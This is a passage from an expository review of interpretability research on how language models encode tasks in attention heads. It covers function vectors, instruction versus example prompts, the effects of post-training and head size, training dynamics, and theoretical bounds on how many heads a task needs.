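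Recognition heads attend to the labels in the examples, much as induction heads do, and the recognition and induction rankings overlap. The top 10 per cent of induction heads rank, on average, in about the top 20 per cent for recognition. For learning, their average rank is near the middle, about the same as for randomly chosen heads.

Both scores count only a head's direct effect on the labels. A head that causes later layers to produce an opposite, without directly making any answer more likely, would rank low on both. The function vectors for opposites seem to work this way, so the method suits tasks with a fixed list of labels better than tasks such as translation. Outside classification, addition shows a similar split, where three heads can carry the number to add and the other heads only indicate that the answer should be a number.

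### Examples and written instructions

A user can also specify a task without examples, by writing an instruction such as "Map a country to its capital city" before the query. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extended the 2023 method to such instructions. They focused on the base and post-trained versions of two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and used about 50 of the original tasks.

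A larger Llama model wrote the instructions after seeing examples of each task. For each task, the researchers kept the five instructions that worked best. They then averaged each head's output over 100 prompts for that task, each combining one of the five instructions with a query.

Scoring the heads also required a prompt that didn't specify the task. Shuffling the answers produces one when the prompt contains examples, but an instruction has no answers to shuffle. The researchers tried replacing the instruction with three kinds of text of similar length and probability: tokens sampled from the model, passages from Wikipedia and instructions for other tasks. All three gave similar lists of top heads, so the ranking uses their average. The researchers then summed the outputs of the top 20 heads into an instruction vector.

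Adding this vector raised accuracy on bare queries from below 20 per cent to more than 50 per cent in the best models. It had little effect on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B when added at the default layer, a third of the way up the model. The heads found with instructions were mostly different from those found with examples.

| Model | All heads | In both lists of 20 | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
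| Llama 3.2 3B, base and post-trained | 672 | 7 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and post-trained | 1,024 | 4 | 0.4 |

The two lists share at least ten times as many heads as expected by chance, so the two methods of prompting use some of the same heads. But at least 13 of the 20 heads in each list are not in the other.

#### Swapping heads and prompts

To find out what each list contributes, Davidson and colleagues also built vectors from one list of heads while the model read the other kind of prompt.

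| | Outputs recorded on examples | Outputs recorded on instructions |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads ranked on examples** | The usual function vector | Weaker, usually with the larger loss |
| **Heads ranked on instructions** | Weaker, usually with the smaller loss | The instruction vector |

Heads chosen for instructions still carry useful information when the model reads examples, more than heads chosen for examples carry when it reads instructions. The researchers suggest that learning from examples is more basic to these models, and that following instructions uses heads that play a minor part in learning from examples.

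Another possibility is that example prompts produce stronger outputs in many heads, so that almost any list of heads would do fairly well with them. Two controls count against the extreme version of this, because vectors from heads on neither list and vectors from the lowest-scoring heads both left accuracy at or below the baseline.

The choice of comparison prompt may also have made the two lists more different. Shuffled prompts show the layout and the kind of answer, but a random Wikipedia passage, the baseline for instructions, shows neither. A head that only conveys "answer with a city" can therefore rank high for instructions. Some of the 13 or 16 heads that differ may do so because of the baseline, not because of how the user specifies the task. Scoring both kinds of prompt against the same baseline would show how many.

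#### Two vectors are better than one, or just longer

Adding both vectors at the same layer usually gave higher accuracy than adding either alone. If the two contained the same information, adding both would probably help little, except by making the total added vector longer.

Part of the benefit of adding both vectors comes from the extra length. In some models, adding the same vector twice (setting the strength $\lambda$ to 2) worked about as well as adding both. The experiment doesn't establish how much of the benefit comes from the vectors carrying different information. A better comparison would search for the best strength of each vector separately before combining them. Other models showed large gains at strengths well above 2, so doubling a single vector may not show the best it can do.

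#### What post-training changes

In these Llama models, the two lists have the same number of heads in common before and after post-training. Post-training did make instruction vectors more effective. In four successive versions of OLMo 2 7B, the vectors improved after training on example responses and again after training on preferences between responses, but a final stage of reinforcement learning added little.

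The researchers also took instruction vectors from post-trained models and added them to the base versions. Three base models then did nearly as well as their post-trained counterparts, but the Llama 3.2 models did not improve. The three that improved could evidently already use such a vector but could not produce a good one from an instruction.

#### Heads that name the task

Yang, Li and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite result. For each task, they listed the lexical task heads active on instructions and those active on examples, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. On average, the two lists shared 73 per cent of their heads.

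Patching supported the match between the two kinds of prompt. When scaled up and inserted into bare queries, average head outputs had similar effects on accuracy whichever kind of prompt they came from. They recovered between 10 and 90 per cent of the model's performance, depending on the task.

The two studies select different heads. One chooses heads by their average effect on the answer across tasks, and the other by whether their output identifies a particular task. The second criterion is also lenient, because a head qualifies if one of its top ten words is on the task's word list in at least 10 per cent of prompts. This criterion uses the same list for both kinds of prompt, so it selects heads with similar outputs.

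The overlap is still informative, because different heads could have produced the same words. The results on examples are more interesting. A head that outputs "cities" after "The capital city of Japan is" may be passing on a word from the prompt, but "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:" contains no such word, so the model must have worked out a description of the task.

These heads also respond to how clearly the examples show the task. For 14 of the 17 tasks, as additional examples raised accuracy, more of the heads became active or their outputs grew. In the prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the answers are supposed to be makers, but the second example is misleading because North Korea is also a country. The model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". Prompts like this weakened the heads for naming a maker and strengthened those for naming a country. An experimenter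 who recorded only such prompts could conclude that the task has few heads, or identify the wrong ones.

### How separate lists add up

Suppose each of $T$ tasks depends on $s$ heads that all the tasks share and $p$ heads of its own. One task needs $s + p$ heads, but together they need

$$s + T p$$

If 18 tasks share four heads and each task also uses six heads of its own, each task needs ten heads and all the tasks together need 112, which is 11 per cent of a model with 1,024 heads. Both "ten heads are enough for a task" and "the tasks depend on more than a hundred heads" would be true of that model.

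A shared ranking can make the two numbers hard to tell apart. It would place the four common heads near the top, followed by the 108 others in an order that has nothing to do with capitals. A vector for capitals might then need up to 112 heads to include all ten that matter for the task. That is close to the size at which the vector for capitals started to work in Mistral 7B v0.3. The numbers in this example are invented, but the explanation is easy to test by ranking Mistral's heads on capitals alone, using separate words for the final test, and checking whether ten are enough.

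Counting different ways of specifying a task also adds heads to the list. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top 20 heads for prompts with examples and the top 20 for prompts with written instructions have only four in common, which makes 36 different heads in total. A monitor that tracked only the top 20 for examples would miss 16 of the top 20 for instructions.

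## Why would one model concentrate the information and another spread it?

Two heads were nearly enough to make GPT-J name capital cities, while Mistral 7B v0.3 needed 128. Da Silva and colleagues suggest several possible causes for differences like this, including post-training, architecture and the amount of training data, but they lacked the resources for the controlled experiments that could confirm any of them. Some evidence comes from other studies of models at different stages of training, very small transformers and the mathematics of attention.

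### Post-training

On average, post-trained models responded better to function vectors than their base versions did, especially when the base version did badly. The gap was wider for vectors built from many heads, which Da Silva and colleagues read as a possible sign that post-training spreads the information.

If so, a post-trained model should need more heads than its base version to reach the same performance. Doing better with many heads is a different result, as this invented example shows.

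| Performance recovery (invented) | 2 heads | 16 heads | 128 heads | 512 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Post-trained model | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Two heads are enough for both models, and the same two could carry the task in each. The base model gets worse as more heads are added to the vector because their outputs disrupt it, while the post-trained model tolerates them. Comparing the two models only at 128 or 512 heads would show a large advantage for post-training, even though post-training had not spread the information.

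Recovery is calculated by dividing by each model's own five-example accuracy, which could also produce a gap. Suppose a vector gives both models 54 per cent accuracy, but with five examples the base model gets 90 per cent and the post-trained one only 60 per cent, perhaps because it tends to answer in full sentences. Recovery is then 0.6 for the base model and 0.9 for the post-trained one. This wouldn't explain why the gap widens with more heads, but it could explain part of the post-trained model's average advantage.

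The results for task vectors point the other way, since in most cases task vectors worked no better in post-trained models than in base models, and often worse. A task vector contains everything that the heads have written up to its layer, so spreading the information over more heads in those layers shouldn't make it less effective, but spreading the information into later layers could. Alternatively, post-trained models may depend more on the original state, which a task vector replaces and a function vector leaves in place.

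For addition, post-training doesn't seem to have spread the information much. Hu and colleagues found that one scaled head was enough to specify the number to add in both the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B. This covers only one narrow family of tasks, but the comparison is more direct because it tests how few heads are enough in each version.

Exchanging vectors between the two versions of a model would help separate the explanations. If the base model's 512-head vector works in the post-trained model, then post-training has made the model more tolerant of such vectors. If the post-trained model's vector works in the base model, then post-training has improved the vector itself. Davidson and colleagues ran the second test with vectors from written instructions. It succeeded in three of their base models, but this doesn't show how many heads produced the better vectors.

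### Architecture and the size of heads

Da Silva and colleagues compared their models by number of layers and heads, width, vocabulary, context length, type of attention and several other features. None was clearly related to how well steering worked. They single out Gemma 2 9B, which learned partly by imitating another model's outputs (knowledge distillation). Its internal state is unusual because it points to one next token with a probability of nearly 1 even in the early layers.

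The lack of a pattern is only weak evidence that architecture doesn't matter. The 36 models come from only 14 families, and members of a family usually share most of their design and training. An effect of head size, for example, would be hard to see among so many other differences, especially if it depended on the task.

Yin and Steinhardt propose that head size has an effect. A head's size is the number of dimensions in the vector it computes before projecting it into the residual stream, so a head of size 128 can write in at most 128 independent directions. They noticed that the strongest heads in Pythia 1B and Pythia 1.4B had markedly higher indirect effects than those in their other models. These two models have heads of size 256 and 128, while others with a similar number of parameters have heads of size 64 to 80. Pythia 2.8B, the one model in which their function vectors failed to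 recover most of the lost accuracy, has heads of size 80. They call this preliminary evidence that heads that are large relative to the model produce stronger function vectors.

| Model | Heads | Head size | Head size per billion parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 256 | 256 | Very strong top heads |
| Pythia 1.4B | 384 | 128 | 91 | Very strong top heads |
| GPT-2 XL (1.6B) | 1,200 | 64 | 40 | Vector works |
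| Pythia 2.8B | 1,024 | 80 | 29 | Vector does poorly |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,024 | 128 | 19 | Vector works |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,024 | 128 | 18 | Vector works, but top heads are weak |

The evidence is mixed. If the ratio of head size to parameters mattered, Pythia 6.9B should do worse than Pythia 2.8B, but it does better. If absolute head size mattered, GPT-2 XL should do worst of all, but it doesn't. The conjecture fits best when comparing models with similar parameter counts, which leaves very few models to test it on. Llama 2 7B shows that individually weak heads can still add up to a vector that works. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that other differences in its architecture may explain its low scores.

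The Gemma 2 family fits the conjecture a little better. In the 36-model study, function vectors worked especially badly on the 27-billion-parameter version. Its heads have size 128, while those of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions have size 256. But it also has three times as many parameters as the next largest version, which could also explain the result.

#### GPT-J and Mistral

GPT-J's heads are twice as large as Mistral's, which might explain the contrast on capital cities, but the two models also differ in many other ways.

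| | GPT-J | Mistral 7B v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 28 | 32 |
| Heads per layer | 16 | 32 |
| Total heads | 448 | 1,024 |
| Head size | 256 | 128 |
| Width of the residual stream | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Keys and values | Separate for every head | Shared within groups of heads |
| Vocabulary | 50,400 | 32,768 |
| Context length in tokens | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| Training data | 402 billion tokens | Not known |

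(A head uses keys to decide where to attend, and values are what it reads there.)

Some of the difference in head counts comes from head size. If each GPT-J head were split into two heads of size 128 with the original's attention pattern, their outputs would add up to the original head's output. The model would behave exactly as before, but the vector for capitals would need four heads instead of two. This accounts for a factor of two in the 64-fold difference between GPT-J and Mistral, but the share of GPT-J's heads that the vector needs would stay the same.

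Smaller heads might have other disadvantages, such as less precise attention, since a head's queries and keys usually shrink along with its values. But Pythia 6.9B and Llama 2 7B, like Mistral, have 1,024 heads of size 128, and in both, Yin and Steinhardt recovered most of the accuracy on shuffled-label prompts with a vector from the top 2 per cent of heads, about 20. So this number and size of heads don't force a model to spread task information widely. Their test differed from the one on Mistral, though. They averaged over 40 tasks and used shuffled prompts, which are easier for a function vector than the bare prompts used with Mistral.

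A head with 128 dimensions may also be large enough to specify a simple task. In Llama 3 8B, Hu and colleagues found that six of a head's 128 dimensions held almost all the variation between 30 addition tasks.

The two models differ in at least eight ways, and any of these differences, some combination of them, or chance events during training could be the cause. A fair test would train several models with 16 heads of size 256 per layer and several with 32 heads of size 128, all on the same data, then compare how many heads each needs. Each design needs several runs because two runs of the same design might also differ.

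### How the heads form during training

Yin and Steinhardt measured the heads of seven Pythia models at eight points during training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and their scores rose sharply before levelling off or declining slightly. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, and their scores rose gradually until the end of training. Accuracy on prompts with examples began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, and kept improving afterwards. These step counts are approximate because there were only eight checkpoints.

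Many of the heads that became strong function-vector heads began as induction heads. Early in training, they attended to repeated patterns about as strongly as the dedicated induction heads did. Their induction scores then fell as their indirect effects grew. The researchers saw no function-vector head become an induction head.

They offer two conjectures about this change:

- **Replacement.** Induction is a simpler mechanism that a head learns first and gives up when a more effective one develops. This explains why the change goes only one way, but some function-vector heads had low induction scores throughout training, so they didn't pass through this stage.
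- **Combination.** A function-vector head keeps its induction behaviour and adds something else. Its induction score falls because it now divides its attention between several jobs. If the combination were essential, function-vector heads without much induction behaviour should matter less, yet removing them still does a lot of harm.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

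The late rise in indirect effects may come partly from changes in later layers. Patching a head's output raises the probability of "short" only if later layers can turn that output into an opposite. A head could write a usable signal at step 5,000 and have no measurable effect until later layers learn to use it. An experimenter could check this by testing whether a simple classifier can identify the task from the head's output at early checkpoints.

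These measurements also don't show whether training concentrates the information. The scores are averages for the top 2 per cent of heads, which could rise because the information becomes concentrated in those heads or because heads throughout the model have larger effects. Calculating the top heads' share of the total positive effect at each checkpoint would distinguish the two.

Da Silva and colleagues speculate that the amount of training data affects how easy a model's mechanisms are to interpret. Among the models in their study with known totals, training data ranged from 300 billion tokens for Pythia to 18 trillion for Qwen 2.5. Pythia had seen about 34 billion tokens by step 16,000, so if other models develop at a similar pace, all those with known totals trained far past the point where function-vector heads appear. It is less clear what happens over the following trillions of tokens,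 and Pythia's function-vector scores were still rising when its training stopped.

The researchers tested one hypothesis about training, that a second stage of pretraining on higher-quality text changes how a model works. They found no significant difference between OLMo checkpoints from the end of the first and second stages. But they measured how answer probabilities develop from layer to layer, for a different steering method, so the result is only weak evidence about head counts.

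### The same design can learn different mechanisms

Changing one thing about training and repeating the whole run is expensive with large models. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, did this with a small transformer that had two layers, each with one attention head and one MLP. The network read sequences of up to 256 symbols from an alphabet of ten. Each sequence came from a Markov chain, which is a table giving the probability of each next symbol given the current one. The network had to predict the next symbol, and learning in context meant using the sequence to work out how its chain behaves.

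The researchers varied $K$, the number of different chains in the training data. With few chains, the network memorized their tables and used the sequence to recognize which chain it came from. The first head attended to the previous symbol, and the first MLP encoded each pair of neighbouring symbols as a vector $\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$. The second head then averaged these vectors:

$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$$

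The second MLP combined this average with the current symbol $s_n$ to predict the next one. Gibson and colleagues call $\varphi_n$ a task vector, because it identifies the chain. When they copied it from a sequence of chain B into a run on chain A, the network predicted the next symbol according to chain B.

The circuit is called a "task recognition head", although it includes both heads and both MLPs. The first MLP is essential because an average of plain symbol codes would show only how often each symbol occurs. For example, ABABABAB and AABBAABB contain equal numbers of A and B, so only the pairs of adjacent symbols distinguish them.

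With many chains, the second head became an induction head instead. An induction head works on chains the network has never seen, but it doesn't produce a description of the whole chain. If the current symbol is A, the head's output reflects what tends to follow A in this sequence, but not what follows B. A vector averaged from such outputs would probably be useless for steering, even though only two heads are involved. Function vectors could fail in a large model for a similar reason, if the task uses only a few heads but isn't stored as a vector that an experimenter can move.

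#### Why the network learned one or the other

The change from memorizing to induction occurred at about 94 chains. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks with that number of chains, using different random seeds. Some developed an induction head early and others never did, with few cases in between.

The researchers explain this as a race between two circuits. Whichever starts to predict well first gets more influence over the output, and so more of the training signal, which slows the other down. Two interventions support this explanation. When the researchers slowed the induction circuit's learning without changing the architecture, the network went on memorizing up to about twice as many chains. When they sped up memorization by supplying the chain's identity directly, the threshold rose about tenfold.

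A network can later replace the solution it learned first. With somewhat more than 94 chains, the network first built an induction head and then, after much more training, switched to memorizing. The researchers estimate that the switch no longer happens beyond around 7,000 chains, because the network can't store enough tables. They extrapolated that number because the switch takes longer and longer as the number of chains approaches the limit.

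This is good evidence that the random seed and the length of training, as well as architecture and data, can affect which mechanism a network learns. Something similar could have happened to GPT-J and Mistral, although the experiment doesn't show that it did. The thresholds of 94 and 7,000 shouldn't carry over to language models, because their training text doesn't come from a fixed list of equally common tasks.

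The experiment also can't explain why a model would use two heads or 128. Each layer has only one head, so one head had to do the pooling whatever the network learned. Repeating the experiment with eight heads per layer would take little compute and could help answer the question. The researchers could count how many heads' outputs they must copy to switch the network from one chain to another, and see whether that number changes with the seed, the number of chains or the length of training.

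### How many heads does a layer need in theory?

A head's usefulness depends partly on what the rest of the network can do with its output. In a simplified version of the memorizing circuit, Gibson and colleagues found that removing one hidden layer from the second MLP, which reads the task vector, cut the number of chains the network could handle by a factor of ten. Adding a layer to the first MLP, which helps write the vector, made almost no difference.

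Hsu and Xu (2026), in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, prove two results about this relationship. In one, a layer reads a list of $n$ whole numbers between 1 and $M$, and its output has to support both finding the smallest number and finding the largest. Each task's linear classifier can only take weighted sums of the output and pick the highest score.

One head has trouble finding both the largest and smallest numbers in a list because it gives each number a fixed relative weight. Suppose the numbers 1, 2 and 3 have weights 1, 10 and 100. In the list 1, 3, 3, the two 3s receive 200/201 of the attention, which makes the largest number easy to find and the smallest hard to find. Reversing the weights gives the 1 about 98 per cent of the attention and makes the largest number hard to find. With two heads, each can use one of these sets of weights.

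If a single head is to support both tasks, its size $d$ must satisfy

$$d\,(1 + p + \log_2 \ell) \ \ge\ \min\left\{\left\lfloor 1+\sqrt{M-1}\right\rfloor,\ \left\lfloor\tfrac{n-1}{2}\right\rfloor\right\}$$

where $p$ is the number of binary places in its values and $\ell$ is the greatest length of a value vector. With two heads, a size of about $8 \ln M$ each is enough, which is exponentially smaller when the range of numbers grows in step with a power of the list's length.

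For a head of realistic size, with $d = 128$, $p = 16$ and $\ell = 1$, the left side is 2,176. The theorem then rules out a single head only for lists of more than 4,300 numbers drawn from a range of more than 4.7 million, so it wouldn't rule one out for a short list of examples.

The other result concerns whether a string of $n$ bits contains an odd number of 1s (the XOR of the bits). Here a polynomial of degree $D$ reads the combined output of $H$ heads. On bits, each head's output is a ratio of two linear functions, so the sum of $H$ heads is a ratio of polynomials of degree at most $H$. Applying a polynomial of degree $D$ gives an expression whose sign matches that of a polynomial of degree at most $DH$. Getting the sign right for every string takes degree $n$, so

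$$D \times H \ge n$$

Hsu and Xu also show that this many heads is enough. For ten bits, a linear readout needs ten heads, a polynomial of degree 5 needs two, and a polynomial of degree 10 needs one. So the same task can need one head or ten, depending on how their output is read.

These bounds don't give a minimum number of heads for GPT-J or Mistral, because they cover one layer with a restricted readout. Hsu and Xu point out that a single head followed by an unrestricted neural network can approximate almost any function, given enough dimensions or precision. In GPT-J, about two-thirds of the layers come after the point where Todd and colleagues added the function vector. The theorems also concern what heads can represent, so a model could still have learned to use 100 heads for something that two could do.

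The trade-off between heads and readout is more likely to carry over. If GPT-J's later layers can work out "name the capital" from a brief signal, while Mistral's later layers need more detail, then Mistral would need more heads for the same task. Putting equally informative vectors into both models would test this, but matching the vectors is hard because the two models have learned to represent information differently.
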